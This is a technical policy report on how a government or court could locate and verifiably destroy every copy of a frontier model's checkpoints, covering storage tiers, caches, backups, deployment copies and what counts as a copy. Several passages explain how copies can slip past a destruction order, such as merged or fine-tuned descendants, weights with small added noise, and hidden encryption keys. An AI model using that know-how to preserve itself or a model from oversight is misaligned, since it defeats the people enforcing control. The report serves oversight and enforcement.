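# Locating and verifiably destroying every copy of a frontier model's training checkpoints

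## What a checkpoint is and what an order to destroy it would require

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what developers can build at the time. Training one takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, and the training software repeatedly saves its state to storage. Each saved state is a checkpoint. Anyone with a checkpoint and suitable machines and code can resume training from that point, so switching off the machines does not permanently end a training run. To do that, an outside authority such as a government, court or international body would also have to order the destruction of the checkpoints, and it would want proof. The authority would give the order and check the result, but the machines would remain under the control of their operator, either the developer or a cloud company that rents machines to the developer. The order would be hard to enforce because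 copying a file leaves the original unchanged and the copy works just as well.

### What is in a checkpoint

A large language model is mostly arithmetic on a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The computer converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds using the weights, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights and a modest amount of code are enough to run the model.

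Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one cycle, a step, hundreds of thousands of times. The machines run a batch of text through the model and measure how far off its predictions were (the loss). They then work out for each weight how a small change would affect the loss (the gradient), and adjust the weight accordingly. The rule for adjusting is the optimizer. The commonest one, Adam, does not rely on the newest gradient alone. For each weight it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With the settings that the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, chose for a family of open models of up to 375 billion parameters, each step updates them like this:

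m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

The weight then moves in proportion to m/√v, apart from some small corrections. The two averages are the optimizer state, which the finished model never uses.

A checkpoint usually holds the weights, the optimizer state and a little bookkeeping data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemises the checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters. It occupies 1,863 GiB (about 2 terabytes), of which a third is weights and two thirds is optimizer state, in this case Adam's averages. The step counter, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator and the configuration take up the remaining space, roughly 0.04 GiB.

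A checkpoint is normally many files. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TierCheck* that the state of a large run is spread over thousands of processors, each of which writes its own part, called a shard. Tao and colleagues' software labels every piece by its place in the whole so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of processors. They report no measured test of such a restart, but if the software works as designed, seizing the original cluster would not stop someone who had the files from resuming the run.

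### Why a run saves its state

According to Han and colleagues, engineers at Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, of which 419 were unexpected failures, or about eight a day. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in a later Meta run on some 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. At 100,000 GPUs, they put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes. Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that every processor must finish a step before any can begin the next, so one broken GPU sends all the machines back to the last checkpoint. Without checkpoints, each failure would restart the run from the beginning, and no run of that size would finish.

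A model's training state can go bad even when no machine has visibly failed. Hardware can compute a wrong number without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced one incident to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The loss can also shoot up for reasons nobody fully understands. Late in the first phase of the K2 Team's largest run, it rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and it kept jumping at nearly the same step when the run resumed from the checkpoint just before. The run got past that point only by returning to a checkpoint some 3,500 steps back, and the trouble soon recurred. Over all of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, the K2 Team went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that similar rollbacks on models of up to 1.6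 trillion parameters stopped the spikes only temporarily.

A developer therefore has good reason to keep a series of checkpoints, not just the newest, so an order that named a single checkpoint would leave out most of the ones that matter.

### The size of one checkpoint

The example here is a model with a round one trillion parameters. Some models are larger, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

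Models are usually run with each weight stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so one trillion weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). The K2 Team's largest model has 379 billion parameters in total, and its final weights take up 758 gigabytes, which is also 2 bytes per parameter.

Resuming training requires more than the 16-bit weights. A single step often changes a weight by so little that rounding to 16 bits would erase the change, so the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of each weight, which takes 4 bytes. Adam's two averages take another 4 bytes each. In the common recipe Han and colleagues describe, the total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the trillion-parameter model.

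Published figures are close to this. A presentation from Future of Memory and Storage, an industry conference, lists a one-trillion-parameter GPT checkpoint at 13.8 TB. OpenSFS (2026), a file-system group, gives checkpoint sizes from MLPerf Storage, a storage benchmark, of 5.29 TB for a 405-billion-parameter model (about 13 bytes per parameter) and 18 TB for a model labeled "1T". That label seems to be approximate. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* gives the size of the largest model in the benchmark's next version as 1.25 trillion parameters. If that is the same model, 18 TB is 14.4 bytes per parameter.

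The 14 bytes per parameter still depend on how the model is trained and saved. Tao and colleagues' software saves 2 bytes by leaving the 16-bit weights out of the checkpoint and rebuilding them from the master copy on loading. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek-V4 uses for most of its parameters, keeps one running value per parameter where Adam keeps two (*Motif 3*, 2026; *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) describes an established way to store Adam's two values in 8 bits each. For one trillion parameters, the totals are as follows.

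| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only (enough to run the model) | 2 | 2 TB |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit master weights, two 32-bit Adam values | 14 | 14 TB |
| The same without the 16-bit weights | 12 | 12 TB |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit master weights, one 32-bit Muon value | 10 | 10 TB |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit master weights, two 8-bit Adam values | 8 | 8 TB |

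The 2 TB figure assumes 16-bit storage, and coarser formats would shrink it further. The number of processors doesn't affect the checkpoint's size. Glenn Lockwood, who works on large supercomputers, explains in *LLM training without a parallel file system* that the groups of processors that divide up the data all hold identical weights after each step, so only one set needs saving. Lockwood also mentions that a common kind of training server has 30 TB of local solid-state disk. One such server could hold two complete 14 TB checkpoints, and the 2 TB of weights would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

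### Suspension and termination

Destroying only the optimizer state might not prevent someone from resuming training, even though it makes up much of a checkpoint. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimizer state essential for restarting training and rules out omitting it, but *LLMTailor* (2026) warns only of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without it.

The K2 Team's experience, by contrast, suggests that training can continue without the optimizer state. Between the two phases of its largest pre-training run, the team deliberately discarded that state and continued from the weights alone, which held the results of months of training. It raised the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) gradually over 1,000 steps to let the model settle, and the second phase then ran for 240,000 steps. The loss was higher after the restart, but the team had changed the training data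 at the same time, so the two levels are not comparable. Adam's formulas suggest why losing the optimizer state is tolerable, since it reflects mostly recent steps and training soon rebuilds it. After 100 steps, only 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, of the old v remains, and practically none of the old m.

The team kept its master weights in 32 bits and may have restarted from those, which would take up 4 TB for a trillion parameters rather than 2 TB. But people also continue training finished models from their published weights. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* does so with a different optimizer from the one that produced them. So the run could still be continued if an order covered only full checkpoints and left a file containing just the weights.

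An order could also cover the weights but miss the optimizer state. According to the National Law Review, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines model weights as numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs become outputs. The averages that the Adam optimizer keeps don't help determine outputs, so an order that borrowed this definition would arguably not cover them. Missing them matters less than missing the weights, but an authority would do better to name both.

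In this report, suspension means a stop after which training can resume from a saved checkpoint, and termination means a stop after which the model can be recovered only by repeating most of the training. Engineers do not always use the words this way. The K2 Team's tool for managing runs has a "terminate" command that stops a run cleanly, but this counts as suspension here because the tool's "recover" command can relaunch the run from the most recent valid checkpoint.

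An authority would have to decide how much counts as "most of the training." The K2 Team's largest model went through 450,000 steps of pre-training. If the only surviving checkpoint came from step 20,000, a restart would have to repeat about 96% of the steps, and it would be fair to call the run terminated. If the surviving checkpoint came from step 400,000, a restart would have to repeat only 11%. The team usually keeps a milestone checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so if only the last milestone survived, it would have to repeat at most about 1% of the run.

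### The four claims inside "every copy has been destroyed"

Destroying a checkpoint means dealing with replicas, backups and encryption keys. Replicas are identical copies that a storage system automatically keeps on several machines or sites, so that no data is lost when a disk fails. A backup is a separate copy kept to restore data after damage or deletion. Deleting the original normally removes the replicas but not the backup. An encryption key is a short secret, often 32 bytes, that turns scrambled data back into readable data. Destroying every copy of the key in effect destroys the data, but 32 bytes are far easier to copy and hide than 14 TB.

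A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, often 32 bytes long. The same file always yields the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with that hash. An operator can therefore use a hash to commit to a specific file without handing it over. Changing a single bit produces an unrelated hash, so hashing can identify only exact copies.

When an operator declares that it has destroyed every copy, it is asserting four things:

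1. The list of copies is complete.
2. The operator has erased each copy on the list.
3. No copy exists outside the list.
4. Nobody can cheaply rebuild the model from what remains.

Completeness here means that the list includes every copy the operator's own systems made, and the evidence for it is records. Strictly, a complete list would also rule out unlisted copies, but it helps to treat that claim separately because the evidence for it is so different. The K2 Team's software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or some 1,800 times over 450,000 steps, not counting the stretches that the run repeated. It deleted most of the older checkpoints as it went, and a scheduled job copied finished ones to Amazon's cloud storage. An auditor could go through the logs of such a run and require that every save and upload have either an entry on the list or a record of deletion. This would catch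 a forgotten upload, but it would be much weaker against an operator that had doctored the logs, since the operator's machines wrote them.

Showing that a declared copy, one the operator has listed, was erased requires technical evidence about a particular device or key. An inspector might read the disk back, watch a shredder destroy it, or check that no copy of the key survives. This is the most tangible evidence of the four, but it covers only that copy, which someone may have duplicated beforehand.

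An undeclared copy is one missing from the list, whether somebody hid it, forgot it or stole it. Inspecting one disk cannot establish that no other copy exists. An authority can gather only indirect evidence, such as searches that found nothing, records of network traffic, and testimony from staff who would have known. Each makes a hidden copy less likely, but how much assurance they can provide together is the hardest question in the subject. When checkpoints have been released publicly, finding every copy is hopeless. The K2 Team, for example, has published 380 checkpoints from its six models for anyone to download, and no one could compile a list of where they all are now. A single theft could make the copies of a secret model just as hard to trace, and the operator might not know it had happened.

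Judging whether anyone could cheaply rebuild the model takes an engineering estimate, based on an inventory of what is left (training data, code, early checkpoints, other models derived from this one) and a calculation of how much computing it would take to recreate the model from it. The estimate goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. For the K2 Team's largest model, someone with all the data and code but no weights would still have to repeat pre-training on 15.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while someone who also had a late milestone checkpoint would need only a few thousand training steps.

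## Where the copies are stored and who holds them

A few minutes after a large training run saves a checkpoint, copies of it usually exist in three or four places. The training software makes these copies automatically so that the run can recover from failures of different scales. If a program crashes, its machine can reload the checkpoint from its own memory. If the machine itself fails, the run needs a copy on another machine, and if a whole rack loses power, it needs one outside the cluster. People then make more copies to test the model, train it further or run it for customers. An operator ordered to destroy the checkpoint would have to find both the automatic copies and the ones people made.

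### Inside the training cluster

Copies of the weights exist in GPU memory before the run has saved anything. There are often many, because each group of GPUs that works on its own share of the data needs the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the main stage of Meta's largest Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs in 128 groups of 128, with each group running one instance of the model. Such groups may hold fewer than 128 full copies in total. Han and colleagues describe a common memory-saving method, ZeRO, which in its mildest form divides only the optimizer state among the groups. In its strongest form, it also divides the weights, so the groups together hold roughly one copy.

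To save a checkpoint, each machine first copies its shard from the GPUs into host memory, the ordinary memory of the computer that holds them. Lockwood's *LLM training without a parallel file system* gives round, illustrative figures for a 500 GB checkpoint. The copy into host memory takes about a second and can happen after every training step. Copying the checkpoint from there to a flash drive in a neighbouring machine takes perhaps ten seconds, so the software might do that for every tenth save. The last copy, to storage shared by the whole cluster, takes a minute or two and might happen every ten minutes. Because copies reach shared storage less often, the newest checkpoint is often not there yet, although an inspector would look there first.

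The copy in host memory can last longer than its purpose suggests. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster used to train Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Its machines set aside a region of memory when training starts and reuse it for every save, so the latest shard presumably stays there until the next save, which for most of the run came more than two hours later. Some developers also keep part of the training state in host memory throughout training to free GPU memory. When Applied Compute trains Kimi K3, the GPUs hold the 16-bit weights, while the 32-bit master weights and Adam's two averages stay in host memory.

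Google's cloud service puts the second copy in the memory of other machines. Messer and Kakurin (2025) explain in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* that a program on each machine sends that machine's shard to one or more peers. It picks one peer close by, for speed, and another in a different block of hardware, which is less likely to fail at the same time. If two machines already hold identical data because they belong to parallel groups, the program pairs them and has each check the other's copy instead of making a new one. So even the operator may not be able to tell from the settings alone how many copies exist. The program deletes older copies once every machine has saved the newest, and regularly backs up the data to Google's object storage.

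TierCheck, the system that Han and colleagues built, uses the same three levels (own memory, a neighbour's memory, remote storage) but makes a full checkpoint only occasionally, for instance every 100 steps. In between, it records each step's gradients in compressed form, keeping about 1% of the values in the largest blocks. To recover, it loads the last full checkpoint and replays the recorded steps. The gradient files are megabytes in size, while each machine's part of a full checkpoint is gigabytes, and they are useless without a full checkpoint. An authority could therefore concentrate on the full checkpoints, though someone who kept one of those and the gradient files could bring the model forward by up to 100 steps.

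TierCheck is a research prototype tested on 16 GPUs, but its clean-up rules show where old copies tend to survive. Once every machine's part of a new full checkpoint has reached remote storage, the software deletes older full checkpoints from local and neighbouring memory, where space is scarce. The rules Han and colleagues give do not remove them from remote storage. The software marks a remote checkpoint as complete only when all its shards have arrived and ignores any without the mark, but shards from an interrupted upload may still be on the disks.

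Copies on flash drives survive when the power goes off, unlike copies in memory. Vallery and Devaraju (2024), two managers in Microsoft's cloud storage group, say in the slides of *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage* that checkpoints go to local storage first and then "drain" to Microsoft's object storage. Each machine they show has eight GPUs, 1.9 TiB of memory and 36 TiB of flash. A cluster with as many GPUs as Meta's Llama 3 run would have 2,048 such machines, and their flash drives could hold more than 5,000 checkpoints of 14 TB. The slides label this flash "ephemeral", which in cloud computing means only that the provider does not promise to keep the data after the customer gives up the machine.

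The broadest evidence on how often checkpoints leave the cluster comes from VAST Data, which sells storage for AI clusters. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025), now a strategist at VAST, analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs on 18 clusters at AI cloud providers. Each run used more than 1,024 GPUs, and the models ranged from 45 billion to over a trillion parameters. VAST's systems recorded what arrived in shared storage but not what happened on the GPU machines. Lockwood used statistical clustering to group the checkpoints by run, and estimated each model's size to within about 15% by assuming 14 bytes per parameter.

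In one run of a model with about 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint arrived every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to copy. Copying therefore took about 9% of the time, and the share was below 10% in almost all of the 40 runs. Lockwood concludes that developers save more often to drives inside the machines and send only some of those checkpoints on. This fits what Vallery and Devaraju say about OpenAI, but VAST's data cannot confirm it or show how many local saves there were. An authority that relied on a storage company's records would also miss the local saves. VAST has a commercial interest in what customers think they need, though here it advises them to buy less storage bandwidth.

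### Shared storage and erasure coding

Shared storage comes in two main types. A parallel file system spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. Object storage keeps each file as a named object that programs fetch over the network, and cloud companies run it at very large scale. Lockwood argues that object storage is good enough for checkpoints because the software writes each file once and reads it back whole. Meta said in a July 2026 engineering post that its training systems, like others in the industry, are slowly moving to object storage.

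OpenAI's storage arrangement is the best documented among frontier developers, although the source, Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025), is a supplier's success story about a customer. OpenAI's training runs save a checkpoint to Microsoft's object storage every few minutes. One storage account can now hold an exabyte (a million terabytes), enough for about 71,000 checkpoints of 14 TB each. Accounts were previously limited to 100 petabytes, so to store an exabyte OpenAI had to set up ten, divide the data among them and keep track of where it was. A single account would make it easier to list every checkpoint stored there, but would not help locate copies elsewhere.

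Microsoft also says that OpenAI's data has two layers of encryption, one that the storage service applies automatically and one that OpenAI adds. If OpenAI alone holds the keys to its layer, Microsoft has the disks but cannot read the checkpoints. An authority would then have to deal with both companies, because Microsoft could delete the stored objects and account for the disks, but only OpenAI could say what the objects contained or destroy its keys.

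Storage systems keep each object's data on several disks so that it survives disk failures. Keeping two or three full replicas is expensive, so many systems use erasure coding instead. For example, suppose a file consists of the numbers 5 and 9. The system puts 5 on one disk, 9 on a second and their sum, 14, on a third. If the first disk fails, the system can recover the 5 by subtracting 9 from 14. The file survives the loss of any one disk and takes up three disks, where two full copies would take up four.

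Real systems use more pieces and more complicated sums. They might cut a block of data into ten pieces and compute four more from them, so that any ten of the 14 can rebuild the block. A 14 TB checkpoint would then take up 19.6 TB of disk space, instead of the 42 TB needed for three full replicas, and the block would survive the loss of any four disks. The system splits a large file into many blocks and places successive blocks on different disks, so a single checkpoint can end up on hundreds or thousands of disks that also hold unrelated data. Meta says that Tectonic, the storage layer under its object storage, uses erasure coding and serves many internal users at once, but it doesn't give the number of pieces.

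Erasure coding makes it impractical to destroy a checkpoint by shredding disks, because the checkpoint is spread across many disks that also hold a great deal of other people's data. In the ten-plus-four example, destroying five pieces of a block would prevent the whole block from being rebuilt. But the ten original pieces are usually plain stretches of the file, so any that survived would still contain readable weights unless the operator had encrypted them. An operator would normally delete the object through the storage system, which then frees the space on every disk, usually after a delay because many services keep deleted data recoverable for a while.

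### Other regions, caches and backups

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one part of the world. Microsoft says that OpenAI has several supercomputers in different regions and moves data to wherever GPUs are free. OpenAI can copy stored objects directly from one region to another, or from one tenant (a customer organisation's separate area of the cloud) to another. According to Vallery and Devaraju, the user lists the objects and creates a signed link to each, which gives temporary permission to read it. The destination storage system then uses the link to fetch the object and save its own copy. Deleting the original does not affect this copy. Microsoft mostly discusses moving datasets this way and does not say how often checkpoints are copied too, but the same command works for any object.

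Meta's older object storage automatically replicated data around the world so that it would survive the loss of a whole region. Meta now considers such replication unnecessary for AI work, and it runs a regional store next to the GPUs in every region where it does AI. This should mean fewer automatic copies in distant regions.

But Meta has also added caches, which are temporary copies kept close to where programs need them. When a large job restarts, hundreds of GPUs request the same data at once, and Meta gives model weights as a typical example. Its software keeps this data in spare memory on the GPU machines and now serves about 80% of requests from there on average. Training data is also cached on flash drives in the same machines and in the regional store. The regional store removes data after a set time, or when the system needs the space for more recently used data. Meta does not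 say whether deleting an original also clears the cached copies right away.

CoreWeave's *AI Storage Without Limits* describes how the company, which rents out cloud GPUs, caches frequently read objects on the disks of customers' GPU machines in any of its regions. CoreWeave planned to extend this service to other companies' clouds and to customers' own data centres in early 2026. It presents the service as a way to avoid duplicate datasets, and the service does reduce the number of permanent copies. But the planned extension could put temporary copies on hardware that neither the developer nor CoreWeave owns.

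Much less is public about conventional backups, such as copies on tape or in a separate archive. Google uses the word "backups" for the copies that its software sends to object storage, but these are the ordinary stored checkpoints. Microsoft says its service improved OpenAI's disaster recovery but gives no details. Neither company mentions an offline archive of checkpoints, nor does Meta. They may not have one, since a full archive would be expensive and object storage is already very reliable. An auditor could easily overlook such an archive, so an authority would have to ask about it specifically.

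### How long the checkpoints stay

At the rate in Lockwood's 800-billion-parameter example, a run sends 36 checkpoints a day to shared storage. At 14 bytes per parameter, that is about 400 TB a day, which gives the operator a reason to delete some checkpoints. Runs across the study averaged 2,125 checkpoints each. Lockwood counted the checkpoints that arrived in storage and does not report how many the developers kept.

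ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept all its checkpoint files. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024) write in *ByteCheckpoint*, which describes the company's checkpointing system, that the files "must be preserved for traceability." Automatic tests read a new checkpoint soon after it appears, and after that hardly anyone opens it unless the training has gone wrong. The system therefore moves older files from flash to cheaper hard disks but keeps their paths the same, so users don't notice the move.

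The Solar Open team also appears to have kept most of its checkpoints. According to Lablup, the cluster saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each over 55 days, or roughly 680 TB in total. The data in storage grew by about 510 TB over the same period, which Lablup attributes mainly to the accumulation of checkpoint files. The K2 Team's software, by contrast, deleted most older checkpoints as it ran.

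OpenAI's retention periods are not public. In their slides, Vallery and Devaraju say only that the rules use the times when someone last changed a file and last read it. A rule based on the last reading would keep a checkpoint for as long as people went on using it. Microsoft adds that OpenAI's researchers sometimes return to an earlier point in training, change some settings and train again from there, which requires the checkpoint from that point.

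Storage prices can also encourage people to keep old files. CoreWeave automatically charges less for data that nobody has read for a week, and less again after 30 days, so people may be less likely to notice a forgotten checkpoint on their bill.

### Copies outside the training system

Most uses of a checkpoint are for purposes other than recovering from a failure. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs at ByteDance had to rearrange a checkpoint's shards for a different set of GPUs. In six months, this happened 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move a model to another stage of training and 19,844 times (57% of the cases) to run tests. Each test put the model on machines outside the original run. The count covers text, image and video models on a platform with many users, so it doesn't give a figure for any one frontier model.

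ByteDance's earlier method also left behind a second checkpoint, with the same numbers in different files, because a separate job downloaded the original, rearranged it and uploaded the result. The newer system rearranges the shards while loading them, so the extra copy exists only in the memory of the machines that run the test. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, an AI company that makes coding models, describes evaluations that start automatically for every training experiment and use checkpoints from runs still in progress.

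Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, creates more copies. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software uses the scores to adjust the weights. One set of machines does the training, while another runs copies of the model to produce the attempts and constantly needs updated weights. Poolside sends them to every copy after every second training step. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends 260 GB of weights to six copies of the model after every step. Each delivery replaces the last, so the number of copies stays the same.

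Only some ways of transferring the weights leave files on a disk. Poolside sends them from GPU to GPU and stores nothing on the way. *AcceRL* (2026) describes other systems, such as AReaL, in which the trainer saves the weights to a shared disk after a step and the other machines load them from there. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares the options for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that takes up about 1 TB at one byte per weight. Going through a disk takes several minutes, a broadcast over the network about 50 seconds, and direct transfer between machines about 1.2 seconds. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid the disk for speed alone, which would also leave an authority fewer stored copies to find.

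Once a model is in use, the servers that run it for customers probably hold more copies of the weights than all other machines combined. In *LLM training without a parallel file system*, Lockwood describes the final model being copied across "giant fields" of servers. Frontier developers don't publish the number of copies, but it can be roughly estimated. Each machine in Lablup's cluster has eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, or about 1.5 TB, which is enough to hold the 1 TB version of Kimi K2. A service running that model on 80,000 such GPUs could therefore have up to 10,000 copies in memory. None would include the optimizer state, but the K2 Team's restart suggests that the weights would be enough to continue training. Deleting the stored file would not remove the weights from a server that had already loaded them.

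Researchers' own copies are the hardest to count. At ByteDance, users choose where a job saves its checkpoints, typically a local disk for debugging and shared storage for formal runs. At Poolside, any researcher can repeat or adapt an earlier training run without asking the team that ran it. Poolside records the full history of each run, which would help an auditor find models derived from a given checkpoint but would not reveal a file that someone had copied to another directory by hand. No frontier developer appears to publish how many employees can read its checkpoints or how many copies they have made.

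Other companies may also have access to the checkpoints. Lablup, SK Telecom, Upstage, Nvidia's Korean branch and VAST Data shared the monitoring of the cluster that Lablup describes. Not all of them could necessarily read the checkpoints, so an authority would need to find out which could. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model might also hold the weights, or it might pass requests to machines the developer controls. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to models from Anthropic and xAI through a service called Bedrock, but the product listing alone doesn't show which arrangement applies.

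At least one government computer has clearly held a copy of a frontier model's weights. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running there, on a classified network that Venado had joined earlier that year. The machine needs the weights to run the model. OpenAI says that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, share the system. Los Alamos did not say in its announcement who could remove the weights, and a court or an international inspectorate might not be allowed to inspect the machine.

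Outside testers may hold no copies, since they can do much of their work by sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Some tests need the weights themselves, such as retraining the model to see what it can be made to do. Developers do not seem to publish who has received weights for this purpose, or whether the recipients later deleted them.

The table lists these places for a single checkpoint. The numbers are estimates, except those documented for the systems above. "Ordinary delete command" means a command to delete the checkpoint from the developer's main shared storage.

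| Location | Typical number of copies | Who controls it | Does an ordinary delete command reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory during training | One to over a hundred sets of weights; often one optimizer state | Operator of the cluster | No; the data stays until the job ends or overwrites it |
| Host memory | One, usually of the latest save | Operator of the cluster | No; a later save overwrites it |
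| Neighbouring machines | One, two or more | Operator of the cluster | No; the checkpointing software deletes it separately |
| Local flash drives | One or more, of recent saves | Developer while renting the machine, then the cloud provider | No |
| Main shared storage | One object, spread over many disks | Developer controls the account; the cloud provider often owns the disks | Yes, often after a delay |
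| Caches | Varies with demand | Developer or cloud provider | Not necessarily at once |
| Other regions and tenants | One for each place someone copied it to | Owner of the receiving account | No, if someone copied it as a separate object |
| Backups and archives | Not published | Developer or cloud provider | Normally no |
| Machines for testing and reinforcement learning | One for each running copy of the model | Developer | No |
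| Researchers' directories | Not published | Individual employees | No |
| Servers running the model for customers | Possibly thousands, weights only | Developer or cloud partner | No |
| Government customers | At least one documented case, weights only | Customer, perhaps jointly with the developer | No |
| Outside testers | Not published; possibly none | Tester | No |

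## What counts as a copy

An operator searching for copies has to decide which files count. A server might run the model from weights rounded to save memory. A researcher might have a version with extra training in coding, and another company might have trained a smaller model on the original's answers. Whether a destruction order covers any of these depends on how it defines a copy.

### Three possible definitions

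The narrowest definition covers only files identical to the original. An inspector who has the original's hash can apply it mechanically. But it easily misses copies, even when nobody is trying to hide them. The rearranged checkpoints that ByteDance's older software left behind, for example, would not match the hashes of the originals.

A broader definition covers any file that yields the same weights, whatever its format. It includes rearranged shards, compressed files, encrypted files whose key someone still has, and the 32-bit master weights, which can be rounded to give the 16-bit weights. The order would need to add "without further training". Otherwise the training data and code might count as a copy, since an exactly repeatable run would produce the same weights. This definition is easy to evade, because someone could add a tiny random amount to each weight, and the model would behave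 almost exactly as before but no longer count as a copy.

The broadest definition covers anything from which someone could restore the model's abilities for less than a stated share of the original computing cost. The examples below use 10%. This definition comes closest to what an authority cares about, but it is by far the hardest to apply. The order would have to specify which tests measure the abilities, how close a restored model must come, and whether the original cost includes the experiments before the final run.

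The computing needed to restore a model also falls over time as developers find more efficient ways to reach the same ability. If it falls threefold a year, repeating the entire training run would take less than 10% of the original computing after about 2.1 years, and the training data would then count as a copy. A rival's model with similar abilities would count from the first day. An authority could avoid both results by estimating the computing needed with the methods known on the date of the order, and by covering only material derived from the condemned model.

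### The hard examples

| What survives | Identical file | Same weights | Abilities restorable for under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shard | Yes, if the order lists each shard | No, on its own | No, on its own |
| Earlier checkpoint of the same run | No, unless listed separately | No | Yes, if late enough |
| Weights at lower precision | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned descendant | No | No | Usually |
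| Merged descendant | No | Approximately, if the other parent survives | Usually |
| Optimizer state without weights | Yes, if listed | No | No |
| Encrypted weights, key lost | Only if listed in encrypted form | No | No |
| Smaller model trained on the outputs | No | No | Depends on the test |

If a checkpoint is split evenly over 2,000 processors, each shard holds 0.05% of it and is useless alone. An order that judged files one at a time could therefore spare every shard, and so the whole checkpoint. An authority would have to judge all the surviving material together. Destroying a few shards would not be enough either. Han and colleagues list a recovery system, CheckFree, that replaces a lost part of a model with an approximation made by averaging. They also use "base checkpoint" to mean a single processor's shard of a full save, so an order that borrowed engineers' terms without defining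 them could cover much less than its drafters intended.

The K2 Team's largest model took 450,000 steps to train. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the 10% line falls at step 405,000, and only checkpoints after that step count as copies. This is a strange result for an authority that wants the run ended, which would do better to name every checkpoint of the run, whatever its age.

The most important gap in the same-weights definition is probably that it misses lower-precision copies. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to about 0.5 TB. Nobody can recover the lost digits, but the model usually works nearly as well, and many operators serve customers from such files. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 TB and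 cites work on compressing weights to make them easier to steal.

A fine-tuned descendant is the same model after further training, which changes the weights but keeps most of what the model learned. It can even outperform its parent. The software company Cognition built its coding model SWE-1.7 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, report that it passed 42.3% of the tasks in the FrontierCode coding benchmark, against 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code. Destroying Kimi K2.7 and leaving SWE-1.7 would achieve little. A model can also have many descendants once its developer publishes the weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

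A merged model combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them. If a weight is 0.30 in the model to be destroyed and 0.50 in the other parent model, it is 0.40 in the merged model. Anyone with the merged model and the other parent can double 0.40 and subtract 0.50 to get 0.30. Doing this for every weight recovers the model that was meant to be destroyed, apart from rounding errors. Whether a merged file counts as a copy can therefore depend on who has the other parent model, which nobody has ordered destroyed.

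A file labelled "optimizer" may contain the whole model at higher precision than the file labelled "weights", because the optimizer keeps the 32-bit master weights. An inspector would therefore have to check the file's contents. If it holds only Adam's two averages, it seems harmless, since they record how the weights were changing rather than their values, and ordinary training software cannot rebuild the model from them.

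Encrypted weights are useless without a key, so only a definition based on identical files would require destroying them once the key is gone. However, an authority cannot easily tell whether the operator has lost the key or hidden it. It would be safer to treat the encrypted file as a copy until the operator has shown that no key survives.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also use its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token it outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier developers routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones for customers. An order to destroy a large model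 would therefore often have to address several students on the same company's disks.

Published figures for the computing needed for distillation vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes student models with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters that learned from the logits of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The students trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with the teacher's 15 trillion, and the whole family took less than 12% of the computing used to pre-train the teacher. The developers had to calculate the logits only once and could reuse them for each student, so a stored file of logits would be just as usable after the teacher was deleted.

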